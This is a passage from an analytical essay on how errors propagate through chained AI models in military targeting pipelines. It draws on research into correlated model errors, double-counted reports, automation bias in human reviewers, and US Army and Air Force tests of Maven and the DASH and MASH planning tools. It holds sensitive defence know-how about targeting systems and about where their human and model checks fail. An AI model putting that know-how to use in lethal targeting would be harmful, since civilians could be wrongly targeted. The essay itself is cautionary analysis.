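These experiments tested hand-written rules and generated code, so their failure rates can't be applied to models that recognize objects in images, but they do show that separate authorship is weak evidence of independent failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Independence is easier to test in target recognition because errors are far more common. With 1,000 labelled launchers, a tester could distinguish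 a joint failure rate of 0.35 percent from one of 2.5 percent, since the first would mean about 4 joint failures and the second about 25.

### How much current models share

Recent measurements of shared errors mostly use public image and language benchmarks. Of the tasks measured, object detection is the closest to the start of a targeting pipeline. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a way to measure overlap between detectors object by object and demonstrates it in a driving simulator. The method calculates the share of objects that every detector gets wrong and the share that every detector gets right. No voting rule can correct the first group or get the second wrong, so the two shares set a ceiling and a floor on the accuracy of any vote. A tester can calculate both before choosing how to combine the detectors.

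Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, share many of their errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 of them from eight families on about 20,000 questions. Right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Bugaud calculated that the 17 models had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict the high correlation across families if some questions are hard for every model.

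When models are wrong, they also tend to give the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Buying two excellent models may therefore give a commander fewer mistakes overall, but the second model may be worse at catching those that remain.

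*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 language models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Legal knowledge has little to do with identifying vehicles, but the ranking stage of a targeting pipeline may use a language model, and forecasting is perhaps a closer comparison for that stage. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

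Results from *FailBench* (2026) look more encouraging. The paper tested 13 models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. For each pair of models, it divided the number of samples both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, which the paper takes as a sign that combining models could help. That may be right, but the score doesn't show that the models fail independently. Two independent models that each have an error rate *e* would score *e*/(2 − *e*), which reaches 0.28 only when each is wrong on about 44 percent of the samples. More accurate models with the same score would share more errors than chance would produce.

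Running the same model twice is a poor way to check for errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a vision-language model clicked on the wrong place in an image, a second call of the same model repeated 64 to 83 percent of the errors. A different model was better at flagging the errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed tangled paths and named a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model, though such a match would almost never happen by chance.

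None of these studies used military imagery, and their figures can't be used in calculations for a targeting pipeline. The studies are still a good reason not to assume by default that the models in such a pipeline fail independently, particularly if those models share a sensor or a supplier.

### One report that arrives twice

Two stages can also agree simply because they are repeating the same observation. Suppose a vehicle has a 10 percent chance of being a launcher, and a drone team reports that it is one. If such a report is nine times as likely for a launcher as for anything else, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50 percent. Another headquarters copies the report into its own database, and the targeting platform collects the copy a day later. Software that treats the copy as an independent report multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90 percent, even though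 nobody has looked at the vehicle again.

This is called double counting, and it gets worse in networks where every node forwards its combined estimate to the others. An estimate can return to the node that produced it, with a new time stamp and a different sender. The many data sources that feed Maven Smart System may therefore provide far fewer separate observations of any one truck than there are sources.

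Position estimates have the same problem. If two independent reports each locate a vehicle with a standard error of 10 metres, their average has a standard error of about 7 metres. If the second report is a copy of the first, the error is still 10 metres. After ten copies, software that assumes independence would calculate an error of about 3 metres.

The cleanest remedy is to record where each report came from and discard duplicates, but networks often lose that information, especially once someone has merged several reports into one. Covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, works without it. For two estimates *a* and *b* of a position along one line, with error variances *A* and *B*, the combined variance *C* and estimate *c* are

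1/*C* = *w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*

*c* = *C* × (*wa*/*A* + (1 − *w*)*b*/*B*),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary fusion of independent reports gives both estimates their full weight. Here the weights add up to one, so a copied report can't count twice. Two copies with a variance of 100 square metres produce a combined variance of 100, whatever the weight. In two or three dimensions, matrices replace the variances, and the software picks the weight that makes the combined uncertainty smallest.

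Covariance intersection can still benefit from reports that complement each other. Suppose one sensor locates a truck to within 5 metres north to south and 20 metres east to west, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives an error of 6.9 metres in both directions. If the sensors are independent, this is less precise than ordinary fusion, which would give 4.9 metres. But the combined estimate doesn't overstate its precision, however strongly the two errors are correlated, as long as neither report overstated its own.

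A similar rule for probabilities takes a weighted average of the reports' log-odds. In the drone team example, each copy alone gives a probability of 50 percent, and so does their average. Neither rule can correct an error in the original observation. If the drone team mistook pipes for missile tubes, the platform will still contain a wrong report, but it won't assign that report 90 percent confidence.

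### A reviewer who has already seen the label

A human reviewer is usually the last check in a targeting pipeline, and people make different mistakes from models. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people and vision models on deliberately distorted pictures. Their error agreement scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical errors. So a person who looks at an image without help can catch some of a model's mistakes, though perhaps fewer than if the two made errors independently.

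But reviewers in a pipeline normally see the label first. People tend to accept automated suggestions without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described in 1999, participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though reliable instruments contradicted them.

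In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped, but even the experts were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, which is when human review matters most in the pipeline.

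These experiments tested pilots and doctors, so they don't provide an error rate for people who review targets, but the effect on a pipeline can be calculated for an assumed rate. In the example with 10,000 objects, the reviewer let through five of 50 wrong nominations. If the same reviewer accepts the label without checking in half the cases, 25 wrong nominations get through unexamined, plus two or three of the other 25. The reviewer also rejects fewer real launchers by mistake, which is the usual tradeoff when stages are correlated. A reviewer who accepts everything has a recall and a false alarm rate of 100 percent and leaves precision unchanged.

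Replacing the person with a second model doesn't avoid the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it shared the mistake. *From Seeing to Reporting* had models review their own draft lists of what an image contained. On images of computer screens, the models confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate, and the review produced no net improvement, although two of three models improved on a counting dataset.

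Hiding the model's label until the reviewer has recorded a judgment can make the human check more independent. This takes longer, and a headquarters handling several hundred targets a day might manage it only for some nominations. The reviewer also still judges the same image as the model, and someone who sees only the cropped image of the pipe truck may well call it a launcher even without seeing the label.

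## Laboratory experiments on chained models

The calculations so far used a fixed recall and false alarm rate for each model. In a chain of real models, changing one model can change another's error rates. None of the experiments described here used a targeting pipeline. The closest one covers only the start of such a pipeline, where software estimates distances and marks objects of interest.

### A better depth model and a worse car detector

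In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested whether improving one model can make a whole system worse. They used a system like one a self-driving car might have. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road, and a depth model compares the images to estimate how far away everything is. Software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points. One detector then marks cars, and another marks pedestrians.

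The depth model actually predicts disparity, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the left and right images. Depth follows from

depth = *C* / disparity,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the cameras. Suppose *C* is 400. A car 10 metres away then shifts by 40 pixels, and a car 40 metres away shifts by 10. If the model's estimate is one pixel too low, the nearer car appears about 26 centimetres too far away and the more distant one about 4.4 metres. A model trained to keep depth errors small therefore has to concentrate on distant objects. Training to keep disparity errors small puts more weight on nearby ones.

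Wu and colleagues trained one model each way and scored both by their average disparity error. The model trained on disparity did better, with an error of 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then retrained the car detector on the better model's output. Its average precision, which summarizes precision over the whole range of recall on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. A second car detector with a different design fell from 33.64 to 32.78.

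The results by distance explain the drop. The new depth model cut the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres, but raised it from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres and from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres. Most cars were relatively far away. The overall score didn't show the increase in error at longer distances because, judging by the figures, the nearest 20 metres made up about four-fifths of the weight in the average.

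A drop of about one point is small, and the paper reports no margins of error, but both car detectors got worse, whether the scoring used three-dimensional boxes or a view from above. The new depth model won only on a measure that didn't suit the car detector, so it is fair to say it was never really better. But a vendor's upgrade would reach a targeting pipeline in much the same way, with a better score on the vendor's own test.

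Wu and colleagues also replaced the depth model's output with the true depths, which raised the first car detector's score to 68.06. Errors in the depth model had therefore lowered its score by about 28 points, roughly 24 times as much as switching between the two models had. A large enough improvement in the depth model would have helped a great deal. Even with perfect depths, the detector was 32 points short of a perfect score.

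Wu and colleagues scored the two pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres. The new depth model was more accurate at that range, but Point-RCNN's score still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Frustum PointNet's score stayed at about 43 for three-dimensional boxes but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 in the view from above.

The likely cause was the training data, which included pedestrians at every distance. The new depth model made the distant ones noisier, and the noise made it harder for the detectors to learn the shape of a pedestrian. To check this, Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors without the pedestrians beyond 20 metres. The new depth model then gave better results than the old one, with 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet.

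This removed the reversal but did not make every system better than before. With both the upgrade and this remedy, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it reached with the old depth model and the full training set.

We can't apply the sizes of these effects to satellite imagery, because the cars in the experiment were on ordinary roads and nobody was trying to hide them. The mechanism could still apply, since it requires only that the earlier model's test weights cases differently than the later stage does. For example, if a vendor tests a new detector mostly on trucks in the open, its average score can improve while its boxes around launchers under nets get worse.

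### Where the extra error comes from

Wu and colleagues divide the error of a downstream model, one that works on another model's output, into three parts. The division compares four error rates:

- *R*₀, the lowest rate that any system could reach from the original data
- *R*₁, the lowest rate that any downstream model could reach with this upstream model in place
- *R*₂, the lowest rate that the chosen type of downstream model could reach
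- *R*₃, the rate of the downstream model that the engineers actually trained

The avoidable error is then

*R*₃ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*R*₃ − *R*₂).

The three differences are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. If the four rates were 2, 7, 10 and 16 percent, the avoidable error would be 14 points, with 5 from upstream error, 3 from approximation error and 6 from estimation error. Upgrading the upstream model increases the avoidable error when one of these parts grows by more than the others shrink.

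Upstream error grows when the new model's output contains less of what the downstream task needs. Wu and colleagues think this happened with the car detector. They also give the example of an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike in its output. A second model that uses this output to identify breeds would do worse. A detector tuned to separate vehicles from buildings could similarly lose the details that distinguish a launcher from a long truck.

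When approximation error increases, the downstream model is too simple to use an improvement in the upstream model. In one illustration, the upstream model places each example at a point on a plane, and the downstream model can only draw a straight line between two classes. Improving the upstream model moves the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line then separates the classes less well.

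Estimation error grows when the downstream model could use an upstream improvement but has too little training data to learn how. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that can draw curves but has only six training examples. The improved points require a more complicated curve than the classifier can learn from six examples. Wu and colleagues attribute the pedestrian result to approximation or estimation error without deciding which. For a rare type of launcher, a shortage of examples seems the more likely problem.

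Errors can also arise when a downstream stage combines two upstream models, because improving one model can make the combined result worse. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 launchers and misses the 10 under nets. Detector B finds only 80, but these include the 10 that A misses, so a pipeline that keeps anything either detector marks finds all 100. A new version of B finds 90 launchers, but they are the same 90 that A finds. The pipeline now finds only 90, so its recall has fallen by 10 points even though B's has risen by 10.

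Wu and colleagues call this upstream compatibility error, because the best version of one model depends on what the other does. They also describe a case in which two models make opposite mistakes that a third model has learned to cancel out. Correcting only one of the two leaves the other's mistakes with nothing to offset them.

### Entanglement and expired test results

Two models are entangled when the performance of one depends on the particular behaviour of the other. Engineers try to prevent entanglement in ordinary software by writing a specification for each module, so that any other module meeting the specification can take its place. A learned model has no full specification. Wu and colleagues quote an older summary of the consequence, that "changing anything changes everything".

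A downstream model's test result is therefore no longer valid when an upstream model changes, because the downstream model receives different inputs even if the test images are the same. In the launcher example, the classifier's contribution was P(A₂ | A₁), its success rate on the launchers that a particular detector finds, and a new detector finds a different set.

Suppose the old detector finds 900 of 1,000 launchers and the classifier labels 810 of them correctly, or 90 percent. A new detector finds the same 900 and another 50 under nets, and the classifier labels only 20 of those 50 correctly. The unchanged classifier's success rate falls to 87 percent, even though the pipeline now labels 830 launchers correctly instead of 810. Anyone who looked only at the classifier's score would wrongly conclude that the upgrade had made the pipeline worse.

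Replacing a model in a chain can change the final output even when the old and new models have almost the same accuracy. *Bayesian Stress Testing of Models in a Classification Hierarchy* (Hasan and Kelly, 2020) describes a small chain in which two classifiers feed a third. When one of the first two was replaced with a neural network whose accuracy differed by less than 1 percent, the distribution of the chain's final outputs shifted. The chain used artificial data, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to other systems, but the result shows why similar accuracy is poor evidence that two models are interchangeable.

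Wu and colleagues retrained the downstream detectors after each change. A military that buys models from several vendors may not be able to do that, and its downstream models would then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

How well the final human check works can also depend on the models. If another model takes over the ranking that Claude reportedly does in Maven, reviewers will get a list in a different order, with different mistakes at the top. Any earlier measurement of how many errors the reviewers catch would need repeating.

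### Finding the stage worth fixing

A poor result at the end of a chain doesn't show which stage caused it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in a system that writes captions for photographs. The system's three stages resemble a targeting pipeline. A detector lists words for what may be in the image, each with a score. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

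Human judges found only 57.8 percent of 1,000 captions satisfactory. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. Blaming any single stage for this error would be arbitrary, because the detector gave the word a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker picked that sentence anyway.

To find out which improvements would help, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct one stage's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. Correcting the detector's output improved the system by 18 percent, the language model's by 3 percent and the reranker's by 27 percent. The designers had assumed that improving the detector would help most.

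Workers corrected the reranker by looking at the image and choosing from its ten best captions. A good choice can make up for a bad word list if one of the ten captions is right, so the 27 percent does not mean that the reranker caused the most errors. Workers who corrected the language model did not see the image, because the model had no access to it either, which may partly explain why their corrections helped so little. In a targeting pipeline, a better final check with access to the full image might likewise remove more wrong nominations than a better detector would, but it could not recover a launcher that never reached the list.

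Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, they exposed a weakness in the next stage, the language model. It assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it produced a caption about a person instead.

Nushi and colleagues also point out that correcting only one of two entangled stages may help little, while correcting both helps a great deal. The number of runs needed to test every combination of corrections grows quickly with the length of the chain, from 7 for three stages to 31 for five.

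Hasan and Kelly retrained each of the first two classifiers in their toy chain on random labels, so that its output was no better than guessing. Degrading one lowered the chain's score, the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, by about 2 percent, while degrading the other reduced the whole chain to guessing. When they improved the more important classifier's accuracy by about 10 percent, the chain's score rose by 4 percent. An improvement in one stage can therefore produce a smaller improvement in the final output, even when the chain depends heavily on that stage.

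Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, used a statistical version of this idea on image-classification pipelines. Their pipelines offered several algorithms for each step, such as different ways of extracting features from an image. For each algorithm in a step, they tuned the rest of the pipeline and recorded the lowest error. The step's contribution is

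average of these lowest errors − lowest error of the whole pipeline.

If three algorithms for a step allow errors of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.22, and 0.10 is the best that the whole pipeline can do, the step's contribution is 0.16 − 0.10, or 0.06. This measures how much the choice of algorithm matters at that step, not how many mistakes the step makes, since three equally bad algorithms would give a contribution of zero. Chowdhury and colleagues use a separate method to measure the part of the error that accumulates along the pipeline. They substitute simple benchmark algorithms and compare the resulting errors at the end.

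The contribution score would help a contractor choose among five feature extractors, but a commander trying to find out why bread vans keep appearing on the target list would learn more from hand corrections like those Nushi and colleagues used.

### Passing on several labels

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from making each stage output a single answer. In 2006 Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng proposed an alternative for software that analyses language in stages, for example by working out the grammar of a sentence before deciding who did what to whom. They treated the stages as variables in a Bayesian network, a model in which the probabilities at each step depend on earlier steps. Their method draws labels at random according to each stage's probabilities, runs every draw through the remaining stages and counts the final answers. Hasan and Kelly credit this approach with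 improving end-to-end performance.

The most likely label at one stage can lead to an unlikely final answer. Suppose a classifier scores a vehicle 0.30 for short-range launcher, 0.30 for long-range launcher and 0.40 for civilian truck. A pipeline that passes on only the top label treats the vehicle as a civilian truck and drops it. If the pipeline instead samples 100 labels in proportion to the scores, about 60 will be for one of the two launcher types.

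Running each object many times costs computing time, and sampling can't correct overconfident scores or add a category that the classifier lacks.

### When upstream faults are a minor cause

Engineers often warn that errors grow as they pass along a chain of models. In *A Start To End Machine Learning Approach To Maximize Scientific Throughput*, Mishra, Seaberg and colleagues (2025), who are developing chained models for an X-ray laser in California, write that downstream models can magnify upstream errors and that developers should test the whole chain before using it. Their paper presents a design and some early applications but doesn't measure how much the errors grow.

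In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of upstream faults and found it smaller than such warnings suggest. They used language models to process reviews of scientific papers. One step sorted each criticism into a category, such as a problem with the experiments. Where the paper's authors disputed a criticism, a later step decided whether they or the reviewer was right. Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers.

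When the category was right, the later decision was wrong 31.41 percent of the time. When the category was faulty, the figure was 47.45 percent, a penalty of 16 percentage points. But criticisms with faulty categories accounted for only 15.73 percent of the wrong decisions. (All these figures weight the criticisms by their number of words.)

The two findings are consistent because faulty categories were uncommon. The first step categorized about 89 percent of the text correctly, so the penalty applied to only 11 percent. Eliminating the penalty would have lowered the overall error rate only from about 33.2 to 31.4 percent. Most of the remaining errors came from the difficulty of the later decision.

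Even the 16 points may overstate how much damage the first step caused. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some papers are harder to judge, and a vague criticism is hard both to categorize and to settle. Some of the later errors would probably have occurred even with the right category, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty would predict.

The experiment is good evidence that the first stage of a chain need not cause most of the chain's errors. But the proportions depend on how often that stage fails. If half the text had faulty categories and the two error rates stayed the same, 60 percent of the wrong decisions would involve an upstream fault.

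A targeting pipeline that searches for rare objects may be well past that point. In the example with 10,000 objects, every wrong nomination began as a false alarm by the detector, and the detector's misses accounted for about half of the lost launchers. In the system that Deng and colleagues tested, the later step could recover from a faulty category because it still had the criticism and the authors' reply to work from. When a detector misses a launcher, the classifier receives no input from which to recover it.

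## What military exercises have measured

A human reviewer can remove many of a detector's false alarms, and a 2021 US Army test gives some idea of how many. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the 18th Airborne Corps' work on AI targeting, described the results at an online event that October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A model alone reached 44 percent precision, and analysts alone reached about 85 percent. When analysts checked places the model had picked out, precision rose above 95 percent, and the work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes.

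The test covered the start of a targeting pipeline, from detection to human review. With the model's help, the analysts' share of wrong answers fell from about 15 percent to under 5 percent. The magazine's account doesn't give the number or type of targets, or the margin of error.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The magazine called them "precision", but O'Callaghan spoke of the ability "to identify what to look for", which could equally mean recall. If he meant precision, 44 of every 100 objects the model marked were real targets. To get above 95 percent while keeping all 44, the analysts had to reject at least 54 of the other 56. O'Callaghan also said analysts no longer had to look through 700 square kilometres of data, so they would have had little chance of finding any target the model failed to mark.

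If he meant recall, the model found 44 percent of the targets, and analysts who could only accept or reject its marks would have found no more than that. To reach 95 percent, the analysts must have searched around the marks and found targets the model had missed. In that case, a reviewer who sees only a cropped image of each marked object could not repeat the result.

Models can also detect things sooner than people. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. On the same video, Maven's software took less than a second. This is a single incident, but it shows how a model could help stop a strike.

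### Recognition under changed conditions

An experimental Air Force targeting model performed well until testers gave it data from a different sensor, on which it was 90 percent confident but only 25 percent accurate. The 90 percent was the model's own estimate, not a measured success rate. According to Defense One's original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the first sensor was used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and the second for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Since the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the test can't separate their effects. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. He gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown.

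Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers train or test a model on and the data it processes in use. Military models are particularly exposed to it. As Defense One pointed out, developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get.

A widely repeated figure of roughly 60 percent for Maven's object recognition comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times repeats the figure and also reports that human analysts scored 84 percent and that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts' score is so close to O'Callaghan's 85 percent that the two may come from related tests. Military Times doesn't say how well analysts did in bad weather, or whether "accuracy" here means recall, precision or the share of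 all labels that were correct.

A model's overall score depends on the weather during the test. Suppose a model averaged 60 percent on a test where a fifth of the images showed bad weather, and scored 30 percent on those images. It would have scored 67.5 percent on the rest. In a campaign where half the images showed bad weather, the same model would average about 49 percent.

Terrain also affects how well models perform. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Models also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

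The review reports that Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. This figure is more useful than a success rate for planning the human check. At that rate, an area of 700 square kilometres would contain 7,000 wrong detections. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need almost ten hours, longer than O'Callaghan's analysts took without the model. This doesn't contradict his result, because the two figures come from different places and probably from different versions of the software. But his saving of more than four hours must have depended on far fewer wrong detections per square kilometre, or on many reviewers.

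People can sometimes notice that a model has become less reliable. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco gives no accuracy figures from before or after. CSIS writes that, by all accounts, Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but cites no new recognition rate. The 60 percent recognition rate may therefore be out of date, and there is no published figure to replace it.

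### As accurate as people, with unworkable plans

Since 2025 the US Air Force has published more about a later stage, in which software proposes how to attack a target. In its two-week experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build planning tools and military crews try them on simulated problems.

According to MilitarySpot, crews in the first experiment worked through a scenario without the tools and then through similar ones with them. The Air Force claimed that the tools made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the crews had done one scenario before they used the tools.

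In July 2025, DASH-2 tested a function called "match effectors", which chooses the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. Air Force officials gave different accounts of its accuracy. Henley's article for the service's public affairs staff, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was "on par with human performance". DefenseScoop quotes a similar statement from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, told reporters that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

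Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that such errors were subtle, which makes them harder for a reviewer to catch. Claude blamed the two weeks developers had to write the software and expected later versions to do better.

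Both accounts can be true if people also produced many unworkable plans. The Air Force didn't publish the human error rate for DASH-2, so "on par" could describe a good result or a poor one. The accuracy claim could also refer to crews using the software rather than the software alone, because Henley writes that the final demonstrations compared crews working with and without it.

Even at the same error rate, software can make far more errors than a human crew because it produces more plans. Two of the vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. About 70 percent of the recommendations from one vendor, which the Air Force didn't name, were valid. Officials said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to over 90 percent, but they didn't report a rerun with the fix. Out of 300 solutions, 90 would be bad if 70 percent were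 valid, and 30 would be bad if 90 percent were valid. A human crew in Claude's account produced three plans in 16 minutes, so its reviewer would have had at most three bad plans to reject.

Nobody needs to read all 300 plans if the software ranks them well. Ohlund said that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A commander would want to know what share of the top three plans was valid, but the Air Force has published only the overall validity rate.

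### The 97 percent planner

During DASH-3 in September 2025, the Air Force asked for complete courses of action, which are plans that combine an attack with supporting measures such as refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people.

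Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one junior airman had no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The 48 percent figure therefore comes from people under stress on unfamiliar problems and is probably too low for an experienced staff doing its usual work.

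The software also faced new problems and received the same briefing of about 20 pages. But the company with the 97 percent result had prepared that briefing for its tool by standardizing the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work each time the information changed, and a mistake in it would affect every plan. The 19 minutes and the software's one minute are hard to compare without knowing how long the preparation took.

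The Air Force also published only the best tool's score. Breaking Defense counts six AI tools from six companies, and Henley counts seven teams, including one from the military. The best tool's score is probably higher than its true rate, as with the top score on a ranked target list. If six tools each had a true rate of 90 percent and each made 50 plans, the best would score about 95 percent on average. The number of plans in DASH-3 is not public, but luck of this size could explain only a few points of the 49-point gap between the software and the people.

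Weather is a more serious gap. It caused the error that Claude described after DASH-2, but DASH-3 did not fully include it, and staff entered effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the earlier fault. One participant called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

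Making courses of action is only one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's model of the process. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, independently and with no chance to correct mistakes, the whole sequence would succeed 67 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since the Air Force has published no comparable rates for the other 12 steps. The same calculation with the human rate of 48 percent gives less than one success in 10,000, which can't be right for real staffs, because they correct faulty plans as they go. A pipeline of machine-made plans could include such corrections too.

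### Three tools in one workflow

Trials of single stages can help a commander choose between two planning tools, or decide whether analysts should work with a detector. The 2021 test is the best public evidence on pairing analysts with a detector, because it has published results for people alone, the model alone and both together. But single-stage trials don't measure how a stage performs when the stage before it has made a mistake. In DASH-2, the weapon-matching tools started from a target that someone had already identified. If that target had been the pipe truck from the earlier example, the trial would still have counted a well-matched weapon as a success.

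The 18th Airborne Corps practises the whole sequence in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco writes that troops find and identify potential targets, keep the lawful ones, prioritize them and assign them to firing units. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. The organizers presumably know where they put those targets, so they could count how many the pipeline lost and how many wrong objects it nominated. Probasco publishes no such count and considers it inappropriate to publish the details of a system in operational use.

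Probasco reports that the Army's goal is to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If the roughly 20 people in the corps' targeting cell shared the work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get about 72 seconds. That is enough time to look at an image, but perhaps not to check how old a depot record is. People in a hurry may also be more inclined to accept the software's suggestion.

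In May 2026 the Air Force came closer to a public test of a chain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes an experiment called MASH that joined three AI tools from different vendors. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and the third built a full plan around each match. Officials disagree about how early the chain began. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools also identified and categorized "potential entities", which would include part of a classifier's job. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley says the first function only recommended what to do about a target.

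In this arrangement, later tools can add resources to an early mistake. If the matching tool picks an infrared weapon for a cloudy day, the planning tool may add refuelling aircraft and electronic jamming to support it. The resulting plan could look more convincing than the match alone, which might hide the error. A planning tool that checks the weather again could instead reject the match.

MASH could have shown which happened more often, but the published results concern speed. Ohlund said data analysis was still under way. Henley reports a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week but gives no figures. The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in July 2026, in which software showed vendors and crews live performance data for each trial. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* includes no accuracy figures from that experiment.

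Ohlund called the MASH arrangement "plug-and-play" because shared software lets tools from different companies exchange data. Tools that can exchange data may still work badly together, as the upgraded depth model and the car detector did in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. If four vendors each offered one tool for each of the three functions, there would be 64 possible chains, and the accuracy of one might not predict the accuracy of the others.

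Greater speed also raises the number of errors per hour unless the error rate per tasking falls. An Air Force captain said his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking before MASH and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. If one tasking in ten contained a serious mistake with or without MASH, the team would go from making about one such mistake every ten hours to about one every two hours.

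## Accident investigations that traced an error from stage to stage

Accident investigators publish what a later stage did with an earlier stage's mistake, which the Air Force's results leave out. Three investigations follow an error through several stages. One concerns a self-driving test car and covers detection, classification and the response to a hazard. The other two concern air-defence crews who fired on friendly aircraft, and cover classification, identification and the decision to shoot. None examines a prioritization model. Investigators start from cases that ended badly, so they can establish how a fault led to an accident but not how often the same fault does no harm.

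### A pedestrian who became a new object with every label

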